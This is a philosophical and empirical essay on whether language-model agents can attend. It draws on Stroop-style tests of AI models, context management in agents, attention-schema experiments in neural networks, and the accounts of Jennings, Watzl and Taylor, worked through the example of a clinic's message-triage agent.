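Long lists alone don't explain this. Patel told Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, that the models named the colours of rows of Xs almost perfectly, so the words caused the errors. Patel concludes that transformers have no mechanism that lets a goal suppress a strong habit from the outset, and that their attention only weighs the habit against the instruction. He expects that more training could help models handle longer lists, but only by teaching them a skill specific to the task.

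Both models date from 2024. A smaller follow-up in September 2025 found only slight improvements in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and similar problems in Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 did the task flawlessly when it wrote a program to read off the colours. Patel compares using the program to a person blurring her vision so that she can't read the words. He is right to exclude this result from a test of what the model does without help, but it would count as a success under Google DeepMind's framework, which applies to a system together with its tools.

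Other experiments cast doubt on Patel's claim that the mechanism is missing. Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, showed 13 models two coloured words at a time. People handle a mismatched word better just after another mismatched word, perhaps because the first makes them more careful, and 12 of the 13 models showed the same pattern. The other model got every answer right, which left little room for improvement.

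Hu then looked inside a smaller model, InternVL 3.5 4B, for features that were more active after a mismatch, and switched them off. Errors on a mismatched word rose from 17.5% to 59.2% when it followed a matching word, and from 2.5% to 20.8% when it followed another mismatched one. Performance on matching words hardly changed. These features seem to help the model follow the instruction instead of its habit of reading the word. Hu cautions that a first mismatch may simply make the task clearer to the models. The features are also active in many other contexts, so they may have a more general function.

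Model size also affects how models handle conflicting information. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, tested 47 models on 4,410 conflict problems, including photographs with misleading labels, such as a tennis racket marked "skateboard". The models did worse when the label conflicted with the picture, but larger models resolved such conflicts better. On the hardest problems, which contained two conflicts at once, small models performed at chance while larger ones fell below it, because they had become capable enough to be misled by the wrong answer. People show a similar dip when they have to answer very quickly.

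Results on text versions of the tests are more mixed. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open models a Stroop task in which a written label stood in for the ink. The models averaged 93% accuracy when the word and label matched and 56% when they didn't, compared with 98% and 93% for people. On mismatched items, the models gave the word itself 38% of the time, compared with 4% for people. In the flanker task, which requires a response to the middle symbol in a row, the models' disadvantage was small enough to be due to chance. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) used rows of letters such as BBCBB, where the outer letters call for a different response from the middle one. Its models were right 40–60% of the time, compared with 93–96% for people.

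Low scores on such tests don't show that a system has no attention. People make Stroop errors too, and psychologists use those errors to study how attention works. Hou and colleagues also warn that a model can show the same effect as people while making different mistakes. In one of their memory tasks, both models and people were more likely to accept a near miss than an ordinary wrong item, but the models accepted a third of the ordinary wrong items, compared with 7% for people.

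### What gets into an agent's context

A language model can work only with the text in its *context*, which has a maximum length. An agent usually has access to far more text than fits, so something has to control what goes in.

Suppose the clinic's agent starts with its instructions, the subject lines of 201 messages, and a list of tools with short descriptions, such as "search patient records". To use a tool, the model writes a request, and the surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the context for the next step. If each message takes up 300 tokens and each patient's record 5,000, reading all the messages would take about 60,000 tokens and reading all the records about a million. So the agent might open every message but only three or four records, including the record of the man with chest pain.

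Memory works similarly. The agent saves notes to files that a later session can search. A common method turns each note and the current request into lists of numbers, then fetches the notes whose numbers are closest to those of the request. This resembles matching queries with keys, except that notes the search doesn't fetch stay out of the context altogether.

When the context is nearly full, many agents have the model summarize the work so far, and the program replaces most of the earlier text with the summary. The agent then can't use anything the summary omits unless it goes back to the original. If the clinic's agent writes "no urgent messages before 3 a.m.", it may lose the fact that a woman mentioned a sore arm at 2 a.m. If she writes again at 5 a.m. to say that she feels sick, her message would then look less serious than it should.

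Arjmandi's experiment shows how much depends on what a program cuts when it shortens a context. When he cut the middle out of the texts, all the relevant facts survived in fewer than 1% of cases, but when he cut only filler, no answers were lost. He could do this because he knew in advance which sentences mattered, and an agent doesn't. The calculation by Gao and colleagues suggests a further difficulty. Agents, they note, often gather more than 100,000 tokens before answering, and if misleading documents do most of their harm when only a few are present, removing some of them afterwards helps much less than keeping them out.

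This selection has a bottleneck, unlike the averaging inside a standard head. Some of it follows fixed rules in the program, such as a limit on how much of a long file to show. The rest depends on which files the model names in its output, and an instruction from the user can change that.

### Thermostats, deer and people

An agent that controls what enters its context may still be easy to distract. *There Is No Agency Without Attention* (Bello and Bridewell, 2017) argues that this kind of weakness separates most artificial agents from people. It distinguishes three grades of control.

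A thermostat has the lowest grade because it responds to a fixed set of conditions in fixed ways. A thirsty deer that smells a bear has a higher one because it can respond to what might happen as well as to what is happening. A person can also consider explicit rules about what she ought to do and stick to a decision when tempted. Bello and Bridewell imagine a hungry man who has forgotten his wallet and sees a sandwich on a shop counter. He can remember that stealing is wrong, work out that permission would make taking the sandwich acceptable, and offer to pay later.

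They support the distinction between the upper two grades with the case of Kenneth Parks, who drove to his in-laws' house and killed his mother-in-law, apparently while asleep. A court acquitted him. He was responsive enough to drive a car and find a knife, but he couldn't consider what he was doing and stop himself. They argue that attention would have let him do both by bringing the action together with the rule against it.

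Bello and Bridewell say that a system has a rich capacity for attention if it has six features together:

- It is limited and selective.
- It can turn outwards or inwards.
- Events can capture it, and the system can also direct it on purpose.
- It favours some mental processing over the rest.
- It helps different processes to work together.
- It makes information available to consciousness.

They credit Soar, a long-established program for building agents, with the first three. Soar normally picks one operation at a time by fixed preferences. When those preferences don't determine a choice, it sets up a subproblem and simulates what each option would lead to. They argue that Soar lacks anything like conscious access to the rules that guide it. They use "conscious access" to mean only that some information is available for the system to reason about, so their argument doesn't depend on whether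 Soar feels anything. Their own system, ARCADIA, is meant to have all six features.

Sticking to a decision also requires knowledge of one's own attention. A woman who has resolved to eat healthily goes into the nearest café, notices that she is hungry and buys a doughnut. If she had known how the sight of doughnuts would affect her, she could have chosen another café. Bello and Bridewell conclude that human-level agency requires control of attention, which is a narrower claim than their title suggests.

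They were writing before language-model agents existed. Such an agent can write out the hungry man's reasoning and keep its rules in a file to consult later. Avoiding the café is a harder test. The clinic's agent would pass a version of it by leaving a folder of outdated guidelines unopened because it expected them to mislead it later. It would then be using knowledge of its own distractibility to decide what to read, which it would not be doing if a fixed rule blocked the folder.

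### Networks that predict their own attention

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano thinks the brain uses a simplified model of its attention to help control it, much as it uses a rough model of the body to control movement. He calls the model of attention an *attention schema*. A creature with one might also be better at working out what others are attending to.

In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) tested this with small image-recognition networks that used transformer attention. Each network learned to distinguish pictures of two kinds of object, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Some had an extra module that predicted the network's final pattern of attention and could switch off some of the attention scores. In training, the picture task had a weight of 95% and the prediction task 5%.

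In the first experiment, one network acted as a sender and another as a receiver. The receiver got a record of the sender's attention scores, either intact or scrambled, and learned to classify it as one or the other. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| | Receiver with a schema | Receiver without a schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with a schema | 81% | 71% |
| Sender without a schema | 55% | 53% |

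A schema in the sender helped much more than one in the receiver, which helped somewhat, mostly when the sender had one too. Farrell and colleagues think that when a network learns to predict its own attention, that attention becomes more regular and so easier for others to read. They cite a 2024 study by Premakumar and colleagues, in which networks that learned to predict their own inner states became simpler.

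The design does not rule out the possibility that scrambling is easier to spot in an edited pattern, whether or not the network can predict its own attention. The senders with a schema supplied scores that the module had already edited, switching some off, while the other senders supplied unedited scores. Telling the two explanations apart would require senders that edit their scores without predicting them.

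Farrell and colleagues checked whether the extra module simply made the networks better learners and found that it didn't. Networks with and without a schema did equally well on the pictures, both at first and when they moved on to new ones.

In the last experiment, pairs of networks coloured in an image together, turn by turn. They scored more for newly coloured pixels and less when both coloured the same pixels in a turn, and neither could see what its partner was about to do. Pairs in which both networks had a schema scored 2.04 on average, mixed pairs 1.91, and pairs without a schema 1.76. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema gradually coloured more, while its partner continued to colour sparingly. This fits the idea that a schema makes a network easier to predict, since the network that coloured more was the one whose partner had a schema.

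Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, built a different kind of schema into transformers. Their module matches the scores inside a head to a limited set of learned codes, reconstructs a pattern of scores from those codes, and adds it to the original scores before the softmax. They report faster learning and higher accuracy in classifying images, including noisy ones. Farrell and colleagues found no such gain on their own image tasks, so any benefit may depend on the design. Farrell and colleagues' module predicts where the network's attention will end up, whereas the ASAC module adjusts a pattern the head has already computed, so it models the network's own attention only in a weaker sense.

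Neither experiment shows whether a large language model has developed a schema without anyone building one in. *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, a position paper by Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues, cites early findings that some of the largest models can monitor and adjust their attention. To check, it proposes finding something inside a model that seems to represent the model's own attention, and then altering it. If both the model's priorities and its reports about them changed in the predicted way, the reports would be more than phrases learned from human writing.

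## Whether an agent with information but no interests can attend

A language-model agent can choose which files to open, follow an instruction against a strong habit at least some of the time, and perhaps monitor its own selections. None of this obviously requires anything to matter to it. Suppose, then, that the clinic's agent has no interests at all, but still moves the message from the man with chest pain to the top of the list. Is it attending to the message? Here is an argument that it isn't:

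1. Attention is either selecting information or ranking things by one's own interests.
2. An agent without interests can't rank things by its own interests.
3. "Information" means either Shannon information or information that means something to whoever selects it.
4. If selecting Shannon information were enough for attention, a network router would attend, and so would a colour-selective cell in the retina.
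5. Neither of them attends.
6. Nothing means anything to an agent without interests.
7. Therefore, an agent without interests can't attend.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks the agent attends has to reject at least one of them.

Premise 2 is true by definition. It shows what an interests account implies about the agent but gives no reason to accept such an account. The other premises set up a dilemma for information accounts. If any selection of information is attention, far too many things count as attending. If information has to mean something to the agent that selects it, an agent without interests may have no information to select.

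A router passes data between networks. When more arrives than it can send on, it holds some in a queue, sends video calls before downloads, and discards whatever doesn't fit in the queue. This is close to Broadbent's model of the mind. A defender of the information account can dismiss the retinal cell as only a part of the animal that attends, but the router is harder to dismiss because it isn't part of anything that attends.

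Premise 6 is ambiguous because "means" can refer to content or to significance. Significance seems to need interests, but content may not, if Dretske, Millikan and Shea are right that it comes from functions. Training made some internal states of the agent's language model respond to text about chest pain, and on a theory like Shea's this could give those states the function of representing chest pain. The agent could then make mistakes, such as treating a man's message as an emergency because he wrote that his bill nearly gave him a heart attack.

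So premise 3 leaves out a middle position. On this view, attention is selecting information that has content for the selector, whether or not it matters to the selector. But the view needs a further condition to distinguish attention from other kinds of selection, because the signal from a hydrogen sensor also has content on these theories, and a device that responds to it doesn't attend to hydrogen.

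### Ways out

One could reject premise 5 and say that the router attends slightly. People's attention comes in degrees, and there is no obvious point between a single cell and a brain at which attention would begin. But anyone who takes this view has to explain what the degrees measure. If they measured bits handled, a home router would be more attentive than any reader, because it can handle more bits in a second than a long novel contains.

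Peter Fazekas and Bence Nanay have a narrower idea. According to *The Philosophical Landscape on Attention*, they identify attention with the amplification of neural processing when the stimulus itself doesn't trigger the amplification. This seems to exclude the retinal cell's preference for certain wavelengths. Extended to machines, however, the idea would include a router whose owner had set it to favour video calls from nine to five, because the clock, not the data, would trigger the change.

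A better approach is to require flexible control. Watzl, in *Earthworms, Google servers, and an important kind of freedom*, borrows an argument from the psychologist Gary Lupyan. If attention were for coping with too much information, an earthworm would need an enormous amount of it, because its brain is so small. Watzl thinks earthworms have none and, as a result, always react to the same stimulus in the same way. This is probably too strong, since even simple worms get used to a repeated touch. A person with the processing power of all Google's servers would need more attention than people do now, because information is useless unless it is organised. On Watzl's view, even a mind with room for everything would have to put some things first, whereas Augustine thought God sees everything at once without turning his attention from one thing to another.

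Watzl gives the bumblebee as an example of a simple creature that does attend. It distinguishes flower colours more finely when choosing correctly will bring it a lot of nectar, and less finely when a spider is nearby. He concludes that attention makes behaviour flexible by combining information about the world with changes in a creature's needs and motives.

The clinic's agent is similarly flexible. If someone tells it that the phones were down yesterday and to look for people who couldn't get through, it will put the same messages in a different order. Whether this is enough depends on what we count as a motive. Watzl includes motivational states "in the broadest sense", which might cover a goal given in a prompt. But if the flexibility has to come from the agent's own needs, the information account becomes an interests account.

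Another reply is that the agent does rank messages by interests, but those interests belong to the patients and the clinic. People's attention can also serve interests other than their own, and Jennings has argued that social media harnesses our attention in this way. But social media users have their own interests, which the apps exploit, whereas the clinic's agent would have only derived ones. The router also serves derived interests, because it favours video calls for an owner who wants clear calls. Derived interests therefore can't distinguish the agent from the router.

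The attention doesn't seem to belong to the people the agent works for. At three in the morning, when everyone at the clinic is asleep, it would be odd to say that any of them is attending to the man's message. González de la Torre and colleagues describe digital assistants as the next step in moving attention outside the person. They expect companies to compete for the assistants' attention as they now compete for a place in search results, and think people may need "attention guards" to protect them. That is a sensible prediction about where advertisers will direct their efforts, but it doesn't show that the users themselves are attending.

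The last possible reply is that the agent in the argument could not exist. To sort messages by urgency, it must look for signs of urgency and respond when it finds them, and a tendency to do that is an interest as Jennings defines it. In a comment under his article, Watzl distinguishes someone who is indifferent between all the options from a creature that has no preferences because it lacks the psychological states they require. He applies this to attention too, so a mind that treats everything as equally central still has a structure. That gives him an answer about babies, if they really do attend to everything equally. An agent waiting for instructions might be like the indifferent person, but once it starts sorting, it is no longer indifferent, at least in how it behaves.

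This is the strongest reply, but it changes the case by giving the agent interests of a thin kind, though no stake in anything. That may satisfy part of Jennings's account, but not an account based on needs, like Johnson's. Someone who holds the middle position doesn't need the reply, because she can say that flexible selection of information with content is attention whether or not the agent's goals count as interests.

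### What Jennings thinks about AI

In a Brain Inspired interview released in November 2022, twelve days before ChatGPT, Jennings said she had seen nothing in AI that she would call attention. The mechanisms she knew of seemed more like "pre-established filtering", or perhaps a winner-take-all contest between signals. None of them had the feedback from a whole set of interests that her account requires.

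She thought artificial attention might well be possible, but wanted a more detailed account of what a subject is before saying so with confidence. She had recently had lunch with the head of AI research at a large company and the chief executive of another. When she told them that AI needed the kind of attention she described, they said they were working on it.

Her description still partly fits an attention head, because training fixes how the head computes its weights. But engineers have since built systems in which attention heads do only part of the selecting. The models that Ho and colleagues tested choose which parts of a long text to open, and an agent's instructions, notes and conclusions so far all affect what it reads next. Its choices therefore depend on feedback, and nobody has to set them in advance.

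It is less clear that the feedback comes from a set of interests. Suppose the clinic's agent also orders supplies every Friday. On Tuesday night, while sorting messages by medical urgency, it reads one from the supplier saying they will be closed from Thursday. If the agent makes a note to order early, a job it isn't currently doing has affected what it selects. Hicks found this kind of background monitoring lacking in Claude, though only over a few weeks of use. An experimenter could test for it by giving an agent several standing jobs and checking whether each one affects what it notices during the others.

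Passing such a test might not satisfy Jennings, because the supply job's pull might have been strong enough to break through without any ranking by the whole set. But the same doubt arises about people. She hopes for a description of the subject in terms of networks, which researchers could use to test whether an ant colony or a social group is a subject. They could also try it on an agent with many jobs and a lasting memory.

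### Five accounts and five systems

The table applies the accounts to a router, an attention head, the clinic's agent, a bumblebee and a person reading a letter. The clinic's agent is assumed to have goals but no stake in anything. The answers in the information column depend on which kind of information is meant.

| | Information account | Interests account | Wu | Watzl | Mole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
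| Router | Only if selecting bits is enough: it sends some data first | No: the interests are its owner's | No: it has no mind to select with | No: its queue doesn't order mental states | No: it doesn't understand any task |
| Attention head | Only if weighting bits is enough: it gives some tokens more weight | No: it is a component without interests | No: it isn't an agent | No: it has no mental life to order | No: it is at most one resource among many |
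| Language-model agent | Yes: it selects messages by their content | No if interests require a stake; perhaps if goals are enough | Yes if its selection is mental: the message guides what it does | Yes if its states are mental: one comes before the others | Yes if it understands the task and commits its resources to it |
| Bumblebee | Yes: it selects flowers by colour | Probably: it needs nectar and has to avoid spiders | Probably: the flower guides its flight | Yes: he thinks the simplest attention probably arises in insects | Doubtful: it may not understand a task |
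| Person | Yes: she takes in the letter and not the radio | Yes: the letter matters more to her at the moment | Yes: the words guide her reading | Yes: seeing the letter has priority over hearing the radio | Yes if her relevant resources are all working on the letter |

The router and the attention head count as attending only if selecting bits is enough for attention. This supports premise 5, because philosophers who disagree about nearly everything else would all exclude these two. Zhao and colleagues make a similar point about the attention head from the engineering side, writing that transformers have no inherent cognitive states and that it is unclear whether the output of their attention corresponds to what an agent would consider important.

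*The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, 2025) describes experiments with artificial flowers in which the Swiss entomologist Auguste Forel found that bees trained on one type of flower were hard to distract. Chittka treats this as evidence of top-down attention, meaning attention that depends on what the bee is looking for. Forel's result would fit an information account of attention as well as an interests account, because training could change which flowers a bee selects without changing what it needs.

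On the three accounts in the last columns, whether the language-model agent attends depends on whether it has a mind. In *What is Attention?*, Wu treats selecting something for a task as enough for attending to it, with no mention of interests. If a language model can have mental states without having a stake in anything, the agent could meet this condition. Anyone who denies that it attends would then need another reason, such as that its states only imitate mental ones or that it doesn't really act.

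Watzl also thinks that "selecting" is the wrong kind of word for attention. A woman who was selecting a pair of jeans when the shop closed may not have selected any. But if she was attending to the jeans, she attended to them, however soon someone interrupted her. Attending is an activity, like walking, that has no built-in end, whereas selecting is complete once something has been selected. A defender of the information account can accept this and say that attention is keeping information selected. To attend to the man's message, the clinic's agent would then have to keep giving it priority while looking up his record and alerting the doctor on duty, not just open it.

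### Leaving out the word "attention"

Some disagreements exist only because people use a word differently. People who agree on what "planet" means will agree on whether Pluto is one, but they can agree on what "killed" means and still disagree about whether Oswald killed Kennedy. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a method for telling the two kinds of disagreement apart. We forbid the disputed word and see whether the two sides still disagree about anything. In a dispute about freedom, for example, we can give each side's definition its own name, then ask which kind of freedom moral responsibility requires.

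Here are two statements about the clinic's agent that don't contain the word "attention":

- It flexibly selects messages by their content and uses them to decide what to do.
- It ranks messages by how much they matter to it.

If both sides accept the description of the agent, they should agree that the first claim is true and the second is false. Neither side is mistaken about the agent, so their dispute over this imagined case is largely verbal.

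People can still disagree about whether real agents have interests, since the imagined agent lacks them only by stipulation, and about whether selection without interests could be as good as a person's over months of varied work. Someone who thinks interests are essential might predict that an agent without them will keep missing things that nobody told it to look for. If agents stopped missing such things, defenders of the interests account would have to say either that the agents had acquired interests or that noticing such things doesn't require them. This choice could again become a matter of wording if "interest" meant only whatever makes an agent notice such things.

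People also disagree about blame. If a receptionist reads the man's message and leaves it at the bottom of the pile, we may blame her for not caring enough to look properly. If the clinic's agent does the same, and nothing matters to it, we can call the result a malfunction and ask who should have tested the agent. Both selected badly, but only the receptionist failed to give his message the importance it should have had for her. An interests account gives us a word for that failure, and we would still need one if the word "attention" were forbidden.

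### Several kinds of attention

Taylor argues in *Attention, Psychology and Pluralism* that even within psychology, researchers use at least three concepts of attention because they need them for different purposes. The first is selecting information. The second, *executive attention*, is resolving conflicts among thoughts, feelings and responses, and psychologists use it to explain self-control. The third, *alerting*, is becoming and staying highly sensitive to incoming stimuli, which helps explain some symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

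Psychologists can measure alerting, selection and executive attention separately in one experiment, the attention network task. People see a row of five arrows and report which way the middle one points. Sometimes a cue tells them beforehand when the arrows will appear, and sometimes it also tells them where. Psychologists measure alerting by how much faster people respond with a cue about timing than with no cue, and selection by how much faster still they respond when the cue also gives the location. They measure executive attention by how much longer people take when the outer arrows point the opposite way from the middle one.

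People have to select information to do any of this. Taylor replies that every psychological experiment, including those on memory, requires some kind of selection, so this doesn't make selection part of every concept that psychologists test. He compares this to biology, where a species can be defined by ancestry, interbreeding or ecological niche, and biologists choose whichever definition suits their project.

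If Taylor is right, we should ask at least three questions about whether the clinic's agent can attend. The agent can select messages. How well it resolves conflicts depends on the model and the task, as the Stroop and flanker results suggest. Whether it has anything like alerting depends partly on the program around it. If the program starts the agent once an hour, the agent isn't ready for a message that arrives between runs. None of these three concepts requires anything to matter to the agent, although the definition of executive attention does mention feelings.

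Taylor admits that differences between the concepts, however many, could not refute someone who insists that a single concept lies behind them all. He objects that such a concept would be useless, because it would have to leave out conflict, sensitivity and everything else that makes each particular concept useful. But a broad concept can be useful because it is broad. *Attention: a descriptive taxonomy* compares "attention" to "shopping", which covers buying in person and online, wholesale and retail, and still groups things that economists want to discuss together. The comparison also suggests why machines are difficult cases. If a printer orders its own ink, we could call this shopping, or we could say that only its owner wants ink and the printer is just placing an order.

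Taylor's argument is also about psychologists' concepts, which may not settle what attention is. Watzl (2022), in *What attention is. The priority structure account*, agrees with William James that everyone knows what attention is, because psychologists didn't introduce "attention" as a theoretical term. People were already telling children to pay attention. If the ordinary concept is unified, the psychologists' three concepts could be tools for studying parts of what it refers to. If it isn't, an interests account could still describe another kind of attention, which would help explain addiction or blame even if it didn't help measure reaction times.

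### What attention would imply about the agent

People might care whether an agent attends because they think they could infer from this whether it is conscious or has *moral status*, meaning that it matters morally for its own sake. What they could infer depends on the account of attention.

On an interests account, only an agent with interests can attend. If these interests are needs, or give the agent a stake in what happens, they are a reason to take its welfare into account. If they are only tendencies to seek things out and respond to them, they may carry little moral weight. We have to establish that the agent has interests before we can say that it attends, and good performance on a test of selection can't show both. A company that describes its model as attentive to users may have shown only that the model selects the right words from their messages, which doesn't show that the model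 cares about them.

On most information accounts, attention implies neither consciousness nor moral status. Taylor describes an experiment with GY, a man with *blindsight*, who could respond to some things in a part of his visual field where he wasn't aware of seeing anything. An arrow appeared where he could see it, and then a small disc sometimes appeared in his blind area. GY never reported being aware of a disc, but he guessed whether one was there better than chance. He also responded faster when the arrow had pointed to where the disc appeared. Robert Kentridge and his colleagues concluded that attention had affected how GY's brain processed the disc without making him aware of it.

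The philosopher Jesse Prinz doesn't accept this conclusion, because he identifies attention with making information available to working memory, and GY couldn't report the disc. Taylor thinks the two sides are using different concepts. Either way, GY was awake and conscious of other things, including the arrow. The experiment is therefore evidence that a conscious person can attend to something without being conscious of it, but much weaker evidence that something with no consciousness could attend.

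Some philosophers make consciousness a condition of attention. *The Philosophical Landscape on Attention* quotes Declan Smithies's claim that attending to an object requires conscious experience of it. If he is right, showing that the clinic's agent attends would show that it is conscious. Jennings rejects the claim that the experience must come first. When somebody says "Will you listen to that?", we may use attention to find a sound we hadn't been aware of. A defender of Smithies could answer that we become conscious of the sound when our attention reaches it. Jennings partly allows for this answer, though she thinks it might fail for things that vanish before attention reaches them.

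Watzl (2014) argues that every conscious creature attends, because it is part of the essence of consciousness to have a structure in which attention makes some things central and others peripheral. If so, an agent that can't attend isn't conscious, but this doesn't settle whether an agent that does attend is conscious.

Jennings thinks that either can occur without the other, although conscious perception needs both. In her interview with Brain Inspired, she guessed that a machine could have general intelligence without consciousness, and that it would need something like attention to become generally intelligent. She suspects that consciousness depends on biology, particularly on the way living cells organise and maintain themselves. She finds this hopeful, because she doesn't want people to create large numbers of artificial conscious beings.

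Her view allows for a machine that has interests of its own and ranks them without being aware of anything. She holds that anything that attends has a self, but she agreed with her interviewer that having a self is separate from being conscious. If Feinberg is right that interests require awareness, no such machine could exist. But if a desire theory of wellbeing that doesn't require consciousness is right, things could go well or badly for such a machine, and people would have a reason to consider what it wanted.
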